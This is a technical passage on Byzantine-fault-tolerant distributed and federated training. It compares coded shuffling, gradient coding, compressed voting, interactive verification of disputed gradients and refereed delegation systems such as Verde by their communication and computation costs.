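In a data centre, moving examples can require sending far less data than moving gradients. ResNet-18, the image classifier in many of these experiments, has about 11.2 million parameters, so one gradient takes up about 45 megabytes. With 45 workers, as in the DETOX experiments, the uploads total 2 gigabytes per round. Each DETOX worker processed 96 examples per round. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image takes up 3 kilobytes, so sending every worker fresh images of this size in every round would take 13 megabytes, less than 1% of the uploads.

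The balance is different for large records. A medical scan with 300 slices of 512 by 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, is 157 megabytes, more than three times the size of one of those gradients.

Reshuffling a whole dataset also takes a lot of communication. If each of 100 workers stores only a hundredth of the data, a random reshuffle moves about 99% of the dataset. LAD avoids this by giving every worker a full copy at the start. Sending those copies separately takes as much traffic as placing the data once and reshuffling it 100 times.

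Coded shuffling is a compromise in which workers store some data they do not currently need. Suppose worker 1 needs example A next and already stores B, while worker 2 needs B and already stores A. The server broadcasts the sum A + B. Worker 1 subtracts B to get A, and worker 2 subtracts A to get B, so the server sends one transmission instead of two.

*Near Optimal Coded Data Shuffling for Distributed Learning* (Attia and Tandon, 2018) calculates how much communication a given amount of storage saves. The table below shows the worst-case figures for its scheme with 100 workers. The last column shows how much the server would send if it used the same stored data without combining examples in its messages.

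| Share of the dataset each worker stores | Sent per reshuffle with coding, in datasets | Sent without coding, in datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 10.9% | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Attia and Tandon proved that, with 100 workers, any scheme that stores the data unmixed must send at least about 99% as much as theirs in the worst case. *On the Fundamental Limits of Coded Data Shuffling for Distributed Machine Learning* (2018) then established the exact minimum communication for worst-case shuffles.

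The saving depends on the network's ability to broadcast. *Speeding Up Distributed Machine Learning Using Codes* (2015), which introduced coded shuffling, gives the reduction as a factor of

(α + 1/N) · γ

where α is the share of the data that each worker can store in advance, and γ is the cost of sending N separate messages divided by the cost of sending one common message to all N workers. With 100 workers and α = 0.1, the factor is 11 if a broadcast costs no more than a single message. If the network has to send the broadcast to each worker separately, γ is 1 and the factor is 0.11, so coding makes shuffling about nine times as expensive.

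A Byzantine worker cannot corrupt other workers' data in these schemes, because the honest server sends every transmission. But the schemes send each example to only one worker, and voting requires several workers to receive the same example. They also need a server that holds all the data, so they don't work for federated clients.

### Extra copies can shorten the messages

For the results that workers send back, copies can reduce the traffic per worker. Jahani-Nezhad and Maddah-Ali (2021), in *Optimal Communication-Computation Trade-Off in Heterogeneous Gradient Coding*, consider codes with linear encoders, in which each worker sends weighted sums of the entries of its gradients. They prove that if the server must recover the exact gradient despite s false answers and u missing ones, the shortest possible message contains

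d / (r − 2s − u)

numbers. Here r is the number of copies of the piece that has the fewest, so extra copies of other pieces do not help. Workers can still have unequal loads, with faster machines taking more pieces.

With 2s + u + 1 copies, the minimum for exact recovery, the denominator is 1 and each worker sends d numbers, as in DRACO. Each further copy raises the denominator by 1. The table below is for the model with 100 million parameters, two Byzantine workers and no missing answers. Its last two columns are relative to unprotected training.

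| Copies | Upload per worker per round | Computation per worker, with the same workers and batch | Total upload, if extra workers keep the speed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no protection) | 400 MB | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 400 MB | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 200 MB | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 80 MB | 9 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 20 MB | 24 | 1.2 |

Adding the sixth copy gives the best trade-off, because it halves each worker's upload while increasing computation by 20%. Each later copy saves less than the one before. With nine copies, each worker uploads a fifth as much as in unprotected training but does nine times the computation.

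The last column is r/(r − 4), which never falls below 1. So coding never brings total upload below that of unprotected training if the operator adds enough workers to process the same data at the same speed. It reduces total upload only when the workers have spare computing time.

The code also doesn't reduce the size of downloads, since every worker still needs the whole model. At the American broadband speeds that Konečný and colleagues cited, 400 megabytes takes 58 seconds to download and 169 seconds to upload. With seven copies, the upload time falls to 56 seconds, so with seven or more copies the download takes longer than the upload.

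### How the code works

The code places the workers' messages and the entries of the answer on the same curve. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and is trained by five workers, one of them Byzantine. Workers 1 to 4 hold piece A of the data, whose gradient is (10, 6), and workers 2 to 5 hold piece B, whose gradient is (1, 6). Each piece has four copies, so r − 2s = 4 − 2 × 1 = 2, and each worker can send one number instead of two.

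1. Worker 1 gets position 1 on a number line, worker 2 gets position 2, and so on. The two entries of the full gradient get positions 0 and −1.
2. The curve for piece A passes through 10 at position 0 and 6 at position −1. It must be zero at position 5, because worker 5 does not hold A. The parabola (5 − x)(x + 2) meets these conditions.
3. The curve for piece B passes through 1 at position 0 and 6 at position −1, and is zero at position 1. This is the parabola (x − 1)(2x − 1).
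4. Each worker sends the sum of the two curves' values at its own position.

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Worker 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece A | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Piece B | 0 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 36 |
| Message | 12 | 15 | 20 | 27 | 36 |

Each worker can compute its message as a fixed weighted sum of gradient entries, without drawing the curves. Worker 2, for instance, always sends 1.8A₁ − A₂ − 3B₁ + B₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the first and second entries of A's gradient, and B₁ and B₂ are those of B's. The weights depend only on the positions and on which workers hold which data.

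The honest messages lie on the parabola x² + 11. If worker 3 sends −23 instead of 20, the other four messages still lie on it. No other parabola passes through four of the five points, because it would share at least three honest points with this one, and three points determine a parabola. The server therefore finds the correct parabola and evaluates it at 0 and −1 to get 11 and 12, which match the sum of the two gradients, (11, 12).

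In general, the code cuts each gradient into m = r − 2s − u parts. The curve for a piece must be zero at the N − r workers that lack it and must take m given values, so its degree is N − r + m − 1, or N − 2s − u − 1. Determining such a curve takes N − 2s − u correct values, and correcting s false ones takes 2s more. The total is N − u, which is the number of answers that arrive.

### Why the messages cannot be shorter

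The proof that no linear code can do better extends the earlier argument against 2s copies. Suppose a piece has r holders, u of which fail to answer, and that either of two separate teams of s answering holders might be Byzantine. The remaining r − 2s − u holders send C numbers each. If they send fewer than d numbers in total, two different gradients must produce the same messages from them, because a linear map from d numbers to fewer always loses information.

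The two teams can then make these two gradients indistinguishable to the server, as in the earlier argument. Exact recovery therefore requires C · (r − 2s − u) ≥ d.

A non-linear encoder could get around this by interleaving the digits of two numbers into one long number, but that would not reduce the number of bits. The theorem also does not rule out lossy compression, because it applies only to exact recovery.

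### From theorem to practice

This code shares Lagrange coded computing's sensitivity to rounding errors, which grows exponentially with the number of workers. *Communication-Efficient Approximate Gradient Coding* (Munim and Ramamoorthy, 2026) calls the existing polynomial schemes for short messages "essentially unusable for systems with twenty or more workers". The paper's own codes also shorten the messages, and several are numerically stable. However, the codes recover only an approximate gradient and protect against missing answers, not false ones.

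Dividing the workers into separate groups of r would limit the problem. Workers in a group all hold the same data, so the curve's degree is only r − 2s − u − 1. With nine copies and two Byzantine workers, the server fits a degree-4 curve to nine points in each group, however many groups there are. The number of workers must then be a multiple of nine.

*Solon* (2021) presents a training system that uses extra copies to shorten messages while still tolerating Byzantine workers. In experiments on several datasets, Solon reached the same accuracy 80% faster than DRACO and more than ten times as fast as the robust rule Bulyan. The researchers also designed attacks that defeated Bulyan and Signum, a method in which workers send only the signs of their updates, but Solon still converged. The comparison with DRACO is more useful here because both systems rely on copies. The size of the advantage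 depends on the network, though, because shorter messages save little time when computing gradients is the bottleneck.

Another approach reduces the traffic on the server's connection, which all the results must pass through. *Optimal Communication-Computation Trade-off in Hierarchical Gradient Coding* (Gholami, Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues, 2025) places relays between the workers and the server. Each relay decodes the messages from its cluster of workers and sends the server one shorter message. In the paper's example, nine workers form three clusters, each piece of data has four copies, and one worker per cluster may fail to answer. The server receives 1.5d numbers in total. Without relays, a code that tolerates three missing workers would require each worker to send d numbers, or 9d in all.

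The relays achieve this partly because their code tolerates fewer patterns of failure. It can handle one missing worker in each cluster, while the code without relays can handle any three missing workers. With relays, protection against Byzantine machines also requires many copies of the data. To tolerate one Byzantine relay and one Byzantine worker per cluster, each piece must go to three workers in each of three clusters, for a total of nine copies.

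### Local steps and compression save far more

Federated learning reduces communication by sending smaller updates less often. The comparison with coding uses the same 100-million-parameter model, with round counts from McMahan and colleagues' largest language model. It also uses Konečný and colleagues' 256-fold compression, assuming that this applies to the whole update and requires no extra rounds.

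| Method | Upload per round | Rounds | Total upload per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per round, no copies | 400 MB | 820 | 328 GB |
| Code with five copies | 400 MB | 820 | 328 GB |
| Code with nine copies | 80 MB | 820 | 66 GB |
| Federated averaging | 400 MB | 35 | 14 GB |
| Federated averaging with compression | 1.6 MB | 35 | 55 MB |

These figures are rough, because a larger model could need quite different numbers of rounds, and only the two codes protect against Byzantine machines. The gap is still very large. With two Byzantine workers, a code would need 28 copies to match the saving from local steps, and about 6,000 to match local steps and compression together. Local steps also require extra computation in each round, but every step updates the model, while a copy repeats a gradient that another worker has already computed.

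In *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, Malinovskii (2026) proves that local steps reduce the number of communication rounds the ProxSkip method needs. A related method keeps this advantage when only some clients take part in each round.

### Voting on compressed messages

Redundancy and lossy compression can work together if honest workers with the same data compress their gradients in the same way. If each worker chooses at random which entries to send, honest copies of the same gradient no longer match. Majority voting could then misidentify an honest worker as Byzantine, or produce no majority.

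To solve this, the server sends a random seed with the model. All workers in a group use the seed to choose the same entries, so the honest ones send identical messages. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019) also notes that workers with copied data can send functions of compressed gradients instead of full ones.

If all workers use the same seed, they keep the same entries, and a linear code can treat those entries as a shorter gradient. The savings from coding and compression then multiply. If workers keep a tenth of the 100 million entries, each one sends 40 megabytes with five copies and 8 megabytes with nine.

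Other kinds of compression are harder to combine with redundancy. If each worker keeps only the largest entries of its gradient, workers with the same data still choose the same entries, so a vote works. But a code that combines messages from workers with different data would have to handle messages that are missing different entries. Coarse rounding removes most small differences caused by hardware, but it magnifies the few that straddle a rounding boundary. For example, rounding to whole numbers turns honest results of 0.4999 and 0.5001 into 0 and 1.

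With error feedback, another common technique, a worker saves what compression removed from its gradient and adds it to the next one. This works with voting only if the members of a group stay together. If the server reshuffles the groups, workers in the same group add different remainders from their previous tasks, so their messages no longer match.

### One-bit votes

The simplest way to compress a gradient is to send only the sign of each entry. This takes one bit per entry instead of 32, so the 400-megabyte gradient shrinks to 12.5 megabytes. In signSGD with majority vote, the server moves each parameter in the direction that the majority of signs indicates, so a few attackers can decide a close vote.

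*Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (Sohn, Han and colleagues, 2019) uses two levels of majority voting to protect the result. Each worker computes the gradient signs for several pieces of data, takes a majority for each parameter and sends only the result. The server then takes a majority of the workers' results. The aim is to match the outcome of an honest vote in which each piece of data counts once.

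With five workers, one of them Byzantine, the scheme divides the data into five pieces. Worker 1 holds piece 1, worker 2 holds pieces 2, 3 and 4, and workers 3, 4 and 5 hold all five. Each honest worker votes for the majority result among its pieces, so an honest worker that holds all five always votes correctly. If one of workers 3, 4 and 5 is Byzantine, the server needs one more correct vote from worker 1 or worker 2. At least one of them must be correct, because both would be wrong only if piece 1 and at least two of pieces 2, 3 and 4 were in the minority, and three pieces out of five are not a minority.

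This assignment uses 3.8 copies of each piece on average. In general, the scheme needs

r = (N + 2s + 1)/2 − (⌊(N − 2s − 1)/(2s + 2)⌋ + ½) · (N − 2s − 1)/N

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 15 workers, three of them Byzantine, that is 10.2 copies. DRACO would need only seven. With seven copies, the workers could also send a sign for each piece separately, and the server could correct each one by a vote, but every worker would then send about seven bits per parameter. The extra three copies or so reduce this to one bit.

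Sohn and colleagues also tested random assignments with fewer copies, which do not give a perfect guarantee. They trained ResNet-18 under an attack that reversed the signs. With five workers, one of them Byzantine, training without copies took 191 minutes to reach 85% accuracy. It took 137 minutes with the perfect scheme and 119 with a random assignment that averaged 2.5 copies and required less computation. With nine workers, three of them Byzantine, training without copies took 750 minutes to reach 79% and never reached 88%. Training reached 88% in 609 minutes with an average of two copies and in 394 minutes with an average of three.

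The researchers assume that attackers alter messages on the network and that the workers are honest. The perfect guarantee depends only on what the server receives, so it also covers workers that send false messages.

However, even a perfect election only reproduces the result of sign voting without attackers, which can differ from the direction of the true gradient. If three pieces have gradients of −1 and two have gradients of 10, the majority sign is negative although the average is 3.4. The convergence proof for the random assignments avoids this problem by assuming that the pieces' gradients are distributed symmetrically around the true one. That is reasonable if the server has shuffled the data, but not if each piece comes from a different hospital.

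### Compression without copies

The main alternative combines compression with robust aggregation and needs no copies at all. It still has to deal with the differences that compression creates between honest messages. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, address this with a method called RoSDHB, which works as follows:

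1. In each round, the server sends out the model and a random choice of k of the d entries, or a seed that determines the choice.
2. Every honest worker computes its gradient and sends only those k entries. It does not have to say which entries they are.
3. The server multiplies them by d/k and fills in the rest with zeros.
4. For each worker, the server keeps a running average of these reconstructed gradients.
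5. It applies a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, to the running averages and updates the model.

Because all workers send the same entries in a given round, compression doesn't create differences between workers that have the same gradient. The running averages smooth out the noise from sending different entries in different rounds.

The theorem for RoSDHB assumes that the honest gradients' spread is at most G² + B²·‖∇‖², as in earlier sections. After T rounds, the squared gradient of the final model is at most of the order of

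d / (k · T · (1 − κB²)) + κG² / (1 − κB²)

where κ measures the quality of the robust rule. The compression ratio d/k appears only in the term that shrinks with more rounds, so compression does not raise the error floor. By contrast, Com-LAD's bound includes an error from compression that never disappears.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving in total communication. If workers send a tenth as many entries, the bound allows training to take ten times as many rounds, so the total could stay the same. The experiments were more favourable, though not consistently. Sending fewer entries increased the number of rounds. In some tests the shorter messages fully made up for the extra rounds, while in others total communication rose and fell irregularly.

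Gupta and colleagues compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, an earlier method from *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, using ten honest workers and between one and nine Byzantine ones. On handwritten digits, with workers sending at most a tenth of the entries, RoSDHB reached over 92.5% accuracy and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 88.5%. When the honest workers' data differed much more, RoSDHB reached 93.7% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE 71.9%. With ResNet-18, RoSDHB passed 70% within 300 rounds and Byz-DASHA-PAGE reached about 44%. However, 70% is low for ResNet-18, which reached 90% in the DETOX experiments. In theory, compression slows Byz-DASHA-PAGE less when there are many workers and few attackers.

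*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) proposes Byz-DM21, which combines error feedback with two running averages and does not need large batches. It takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to reduce the gradient's length to ε, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many rounds. With a variant that reduces sampling noise, halving ε takes about eight times as many.

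RoSDHB suits a few hospitals better than millions of phones, because the server has to store a running average for every client, and a phone that takes part only once does not build up a useful one. Malinovskii proves that a different method, which limits how much each client's gradient can appear to change, can tolerate Byzantine clients even when only some clients take part in each round. RoSDHB also takes a single step per round, with local steps left to future work.

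The main weakness of compression without data copies is still its error floor of κG². A data centre that can remove this floor by shuffling has less need for copies, although they still offer exact recovery. The floor is highest when clients hold very different private data. Copies would help most in that case, but the server cannot make them.

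## Can the server check doubtful results instead of copying everything?

If the server can compute a few gradients itself, it needs only s + 1 copies of each piece of work to tolerate s attackers, while a majority vote needs 2s + 1. When copies disagree, the server recomputes the gradient to find out who sent a false result. A server that checks only some rounds, chosen at random, needs fewer than two copies on average. Using fewer copies means extra exchanges of messages or a delay before the server catches an attacker. Somebody other than the original worker must also be able to see the disputed data.

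### Searching for the disputed example

Hofmeister and colleagues use groups that share the same examples, as in DRACO's repetition code, but with only s + 1 workers in each. If all the sums from a group agree, they are correct, because at least one worker in it is honest. If two workers send different sums, the server searches for a single example on which they disagree.

1. The server picks one parameter for which the two sums differ. During the search, the workers send only the number for that parameter, not whole gradients.
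2. It asks both workers for the sum over the first half of the examples and obtains their sums for the second half by subtraction.
3. The workers must disagree on at least one half. The server splits that half again and continues until one example is left.
4. The server computes the gradient of this example and excludes any worker that gave a different value.

A Byzantine worker cannot avoid detection by changing its answers partway through the search. At each step, the two halves add up to a total that the workers dispute, so they must also dispute at least one half, and the search always ends at a disputed example. Each search identifies at least one Byzantine worker and never misidentifies an honest one, so the server needs at most s searches.

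### Three players and eight envelopes

*Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations*, a longer version of the work from 2024, explains the search as a game. Alice, Bob and Carol know the numbers in eight envelopes, and Dan wants to find their sum. Two of the three players are liars, but Dan does not know which two. They claim the following:

| | Envelope 1 | Envelope 2 | Envelopes 3 to 8 | Sum |
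|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 3 | 4 each | 28 |
| Bob | 2 | 7 | 4 each | 33 |
| Carol | 2 | 3 | 4 each | 29 |

Carol is in the majority on every envelope, but two of the three players are lying, so any of them could be the honest one.

Dan first compares Alice with Carol. Alice claims a total of 12 for the first four envelopes, and Carol claims 13. They claim 4 and 5 for the first two, and 1 and 2 for envelope 1. Dan opens envelope 1, finds a 2 and excludes Alice. He then compares Bob with Carol. Bob claims 17 for the first four envelopes and 9 for the first two, while Carol claims 13 and 5. Both claim 2 for envelope 1, so they must disagree on envelope 2. Dan opens it, finds a 3, excludes Bob and accepts Carol's sum of 29.

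This took 12 questions, because Dan could reuse Carol's answers from the first search. The worst case is 14, while asking every player for every number would take 24. Dan did have to open two envelopes. After the first, he knew that Alice was lying, but either Bob or Carol could still have been honest.

In training, each number is the gradient of one example, and opening an envelope means that the server computes that gradient.

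### Trading copies for computation and rounds

Extra copies reduce the server's work. With s + v copies, every group has at least v honest workers, so the server can reject any value that fewer than v workers support. Each time the server still has to compute a gradient, it identifies at least v Byzantine workers, so it computes at most ⌊s/v⌋ gradients.

Hofmeister and colleagues prove that no scheme with such groups can guarantee exact recovery with fewer checks. The attackers can split into teams of v, each falsifying a different example. For each example, v workers report one value and s report another, and either side could be honest. If the server leaves one of these disputes unchecked, it may get the sum wrong.

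The searches take at most (s + 1 − v) · ⌈log₂ p⌉ rounds, where p is the number of examples in a group and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With ten Byzantine workers and one group that holds 10,000 examples, the options include these:

| Copies | v | Gradients the server computes, at most | Extra rounds, at most | Total upload, relative to 21 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 10 | 140 | 52% |
| 12 | 2 | 5 | 126 | 57% |
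| 15 | 5 | 2 | 84 | 71% |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 14 | 95% |
| 21 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The searches add almost nothing to the upload. In Hofmeister and colleagues' example, each gradient is 2 megabytes, while all ten searches together generate less than 600 bytes of traffic by their formula. The server also computes only ten gradients, compared with 10,000 for each worker.

The number of rounds is a bigger drawback. The 2024 version reduces upload further by having one worker propose each partial sum and the other accept or reject it with a single bit. But the proposal and the reply take separate rounds, which raises the worst case from 140 rounds to 290. In a data centre where an exchange takes a millisecond, 290 rounds take less than a third of a second. If the Byzantine workers stay the same and the server excludes them permanently, it needs at most ten searches in the whole training run instead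 of ten per step.

This is harder to do on phones. At a tenth of a second per exchange, 140 rounds take 14 seconds, and both phones in a dispute have to stay connected until their search ends. Lost connections also threaten the guarantee. With 11 copies, a group may have only one honest phone, and if it drops out, the ten Byzantine phones can agree on a false sum without starting a dispute. If each phone has a 5% chance of dropping out, at least one of the 11 does so in 43% of rounds.

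To tolerate u missing phones, v must be at least u + 1, and the server may have to compute ⌊s/(v − u)⌋ gradients. Twelve copies are therefore enough to tolerate ten Byzantine phones and one missing phone, but the server may have to compute up to ten gradients. A Byzantine phone could also go silent just before a search exposes it. The server can ignore the silent phone for that round, but it cannot tell whether the phone was Byzantine or honest.

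### When workers hold different pieces

In an overlapping assignment, such as DRACO's cyclic code, the server has no identical messages to compare. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (Jain, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) compares groups of workers instead.

The smallest example has three workers, one of them Byzantine, and three pieces of data with two copies of each. If the pieces have gradients of 2, 3 and 1, their sum is 6.

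| Worker | Pieces held | Message | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Half the first gradient plus the second | 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | The second gradient minus the third | 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | Half the first gradient plus the third | 2 |

The server can get the total by adding the messages of workers 1 and 3, or by adding worker 2's message to twice worker 3's. Both methods give 6. If worker 3 sends 5 instead of 2, they give 9 and 12. Worker 3's message counts once in one total and twice in the other, so a false value always changes the two totals by different amounts. The server then uses binary search to find a piece on which the groups disagree, and computes that piece's gradient.

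In general, the server compares s + 1 groups that differ in one worker each. Jain and colleagues prove that with fewer groups, the attackers could make every group return the same false total. Their method works for any assignment that gives every example the same number of copies, but the server may have to compute s + 1 − v gradients. With ten attackers and 15 copies, that is six gradients, compared with two when each group shares all its data. The paper gives a limit of s rounds, but each round contains a full search by halves, so the number of exchanges remains large.

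Rajesh and colleagues apply the idea to jobs in which the server needs every individual result, not just a sum. The server first rejects any answer that fewer than v workers returned. It then recomputes the task with the most disagreement and excludes the workers that got it wrong. It can settle some of the remaining disputes by logic alone. If the same v workers dissent on two tasks, against a different set of s workers each time, the dissenters must be Byzantine, because otherwise there would be more Byzantine workers than the assumed maximum of s.

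The number of tasks the server must recompute also depends on how the workers' tasks overlap, because attackers can only falsify tasks they hold. With ten attackers, 11 copies of each task and a cyclic assignment, the server recomputes at most six tasks if there are as many tasks as workers. Once there are five times as many tasks as workers, the limit returns to ten.

Rajesh and colleagues also reduce the upload by having one worker send the result of each task while the others confirm or reject it with one bit. For 100 tasks, the workers then send at most 109 full results instead of 1,100, but the server may need several rounds to replace senders whose results were false.

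### Checking at random

The methods above always make at least s + 1 copies, even if nobody attacks. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, the 2019 report by Gupta and Vaidya, proposes copying work only when the server decides to check it.

1. In each round, the server gives every example to one worker and collects the gradients.
2. With probability q, it then checks the round by giving each example to s more workers.
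3. If the s + 1 answers for an example disagree, the server gives it to another s workers and takes a majority vote.
4. The server excludes the workers that the vote exposes.

The server decides whether to check only after the first answers have arrived, so an attacker cannot behave well just for the checks. The vote also means the server does not have to compute any gradients.

The expected number of copies follows from the probability of a check. If all the answers agree, each example has one copy in an unchecked round and s + 1 in a checked one, so the average is

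(1 − q) · 1 + q · (s + 1) = 1 + qs

If every check led to a vote on every example, the average would be

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (2s + 1) = 1 + 2qs

For ten Byzantine workers and q = 0.05, that is between 1.5 and 2 copies. Over a long run the average stays close to 1.5, because each vote exposes at least one of the ten attackers, so at most ten rounds can need a vote.

Gupta and Vaidya measure the extra computation differently, by the share of computed gradients that the server uses in its updates. They give a lower limit of 1 − 2qs/(2s + 1) on the expected share, which is 95% in this example. Over the whole run, however, the server uses only between a half and two thirds of the gradients that the workers compute. The formula gives a higher figure because it averages the share over rounds, so the rounds that need the most computation get little weight.

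Fewer checks also give attackers more time. If a worker falsifies its gradient with probability a in each round, its chance of remaining undetected after t rounds is at most (1 − qa)^t. For a worker that attacks every time, with q = 0.05, this is about 0.6% after 100 rounds. On average, 19 of its false gradients get through before the server catches one. Attacking less often delays detection but does not change this average, since the server still checks one false gradient in 20.

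Exact recovery therefore no longer holds in every round. Gupta and Vaidya aim instead for a model that eventually reaches a minimum of the loss. They argue that it can do so despite temporary damage, because gradient descent converges from any starting point. This argument suits a bowl-shaped loss, but a neural network has many minima, and early damage could lead it to a worse one. The argument also assumes that enough training remains to repair the damage, yet an attacker that behaves honestly until the last round has a 95% chance of getting a false gradient into the finished model.

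An adaptive version makes late attacks easier, because it checks often while the loss is high and less often as the loss falls. For ten attackers that always send false gradients, its formula gives a checking probability of q = 0.91 at a loss of 2.3, roughly the loss of a classifier guessing at random among ten classes. At a loss of 0.1, q is only 0.10. Early rounds therefore need about ten copies per gradient on average, and late ones about two. Gupta and Vaidya also suggest checking unusual gradients and unreliable workers more often, which would target the checks better but would not catch a well-disguised attack.

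### A referee for a whole training run

Refereed delegation settles disputes over a complete training run. A client who lacks the resources to train a model gives the whole job to each of two or more providers and compares the models they return. If the models differ, a referee, who may be the client, determines which one is wrong. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed the method for ordinary computer programs in 2013. Two runs that start in the same state and end in different ones must diverge at some first step, and the referee only has to repeat that step.

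Arun and colleagues adapt this to neural networks in their system, Verde. The model's state can take up many gigabytes, so providers send hashes of it, short fingerprints that in practice differ whenever the states do. Suppose a job has 8,000 steps, and each provider saves a checkpoint every 400 steps.

1. The referee compares the hashes of the 20 checkpoints and finds the first pair that differ. The runs diverged somewhere in the 400 steps before them.
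2. Both providers repeat those 400 steps, with a hash every 20 steps. They then repeat the disputed 20, with a hash after every step, which identifies the first disputed step.
3. For that step, each provider lists every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation for which the lists differ.
4. If the lists name different operations, the referee consults the specification of the model. If the inputs differ, the referee compares them with earlier hashes that both providers accepted. If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats the operation.

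Each provider repeats 421 steps, or 5.3% of the job. More frequent checkpoints reduce this repetition but need more storage. Arun and colleagues estimate that, for a language model with eight billion parameters, 20 checkpoints would take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 would take a few terabytes. Repeating one operation takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

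One honest provider is enough, so s + 1 providers can tolerate s Byzantine ones. If all of them are dishonest, the referee still accepts one of the false models. Every provider trains the whole model, so the computation at least doubles, and honest providers must also produce bit-for-bit identical results. With the 67% slowdown that Arun and colleagues measured for reproducible arithmetic on an A100, two providers use about 3.3 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. A single provider could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it followed the instructions, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times the original computation.

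TAO, Yao and colleagues' system, tolerates small rounding differences. If a difference is too large, a coordinator narrows the dispute to one operation and checks its result against the worst possible rounding error. If that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee recomputes the operation and votes, so the method again relies on an honest majority, but only for that operation.

Tolerances are harder to use in training than in running a finished model. *Verde Verification System In Production*, by Verde's developer Gensyn, points out that small rounding differences would grow into large ones over a training run. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a service that uses Verde outside training, to let others verify evaluations of models.

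A referee can also compare finished models without examining how anyone trained them. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a learner who has to choose the more accurate of two models with help from two competing provers, one of them honest. In the simplest version, the learner sends both provers a sample of inputs, and they report the models' answers and the correct ones. If the reports differ, the learner checks one disputed value and accepts all the other values from the prover that got it right. Needing only one check helps if finding a correct answer takes an expensive laboratory experiment. This kind of comparison could also reject a model that Verde would accept because the provider trained it correctly, even though the data was poisoned.

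### Who has to see the data?

To recompute a result, somebody needs the data behind it:

| Method | Who recomputes a disputed result | Who must have access to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Search by halves | The server, one example at a time | s + v workers, and the server for any example in dispute |
| Random checks by workers | Up to 2s other workers | Every worker that the server may call on |
| Random checks by the server | The server | The original worker and the server |
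| Verde | The referee, one operation | All the providers and the referee |

The server reads only a few examples in the search by halves, but the attackers choose which ones by deciding what to falsify, so the server must be able to obtain any example in the dataset. If hospitals pooled their records among themselves, a Byzantine hospital could force any record it held to be disclosed to the server by lying about that record's gradient.

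Verde's referee has the training data from the start. In principle, a referee could settle a dispute with only hashes of the data, plus the actual inputs to the one disputed operation. But if that operation is in the network's first layer, its inputs may be training examples.

Random checks by the server are the only method in the table that works with r = 1, but in federated learning a hospital would still have to hand over a batch of records whenever the server chose to check it. With q = 0.05, it would disclose an average of five batches every 100 rounds. The check would also miss invented data. Gupta and Vaidya recognise that when workers hold their own data, the server must validate the data as well as the gradients, and they say most existing tools for this require a lot of computation.

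## Does redundancy work when machines communicate rarely?

Redundancy can work when machines communicate rarely, because a single vote can check hundreds of training steps. Voting less often reduces communication but not computation, and the model copies on honest machines have to stay identical through all those steps. Phones are poor candidates even if privacy is no obstacle, since they join and leave during training and an attacker may register many of them. Volunteers who train language models on public data over the internet could repeat one another's work, but the largest such runs mostly check it in other ways.

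### One vote for hundreds of steps

The case for voting on local training rests on reasoning rather than an experiment. If several machines start from the same model, process the same examples in the same order, draw the same random numbers and round in the same way, they will hold identical models after 500 steps, just as they would after one. The server can therefore check every step with a single majority vote on the final models. An attacker who changes a step either alters the final model, which then no longer matches the honest machines' models, or leaves it unchanged and does no harm.

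The copies must also have the same optimizer state. Many optimizers, including the widely used AdamW, keep running averages of past gradients, and a machine may carry these from one round to the next. A machine that joins a voting group late needs a copy of the group's averages, or the whole group has to reset them.

Local steps do not change the number of copies needed for exact recovery, which here means obtaining the same model as an attack-free run with the same local steps. The proof that 2s copies are too few does not depend on the results being gradients, so exact recovery still takes 2s + 1.

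Take 15 machines that train a model with 100 million parameters for 64,000 steps, with three copies of each piece of work:

| | Upload per machine | Steps computed per machine | Different batches per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote after every step | 25.6 TB | 64,000 | 5 |
| Vote every 500 steps | 51 GB | 64,000 | 5 |
| Vote every 500 steps, comparing hashes | 17 GB on average | 64,000 | 5 |
| No copies, one upload every 500 steps | 51 GB | 64,000 | 15 |

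In the third row, each machine first sends a hash of its result. The server takes a majority vote on the hashes and asks one machine in the majority for the full update. If the update does not match the hash, the server can ask another machine in the majority. Copies then add almost nothing to the upload for each batch, but they still triple the computation.

With only s + 1 copies, a referee could settle disagreements by searching for the first disputed step, as in Arun and colleagues' system, Verde. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposes a similar search when a client has an auditor repeat a training job.

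A failed vote puts more work at risk when rounds are long. If a group of three loses a machine and the other two disagree, the server has to discard 500 steps of work from each of them or start a search.

### How rounding differences grow

Honest machines with different hardware may round differently, and local training gives these differences time to grow. A simple model shows how. Let e be the difference between two honest copies in one parameter, η the step size, λ the curvature of the loss and ε the new rounding difference that each step adds. Gradient descent then gives

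e_new = (1 − ηλ)·e + ε

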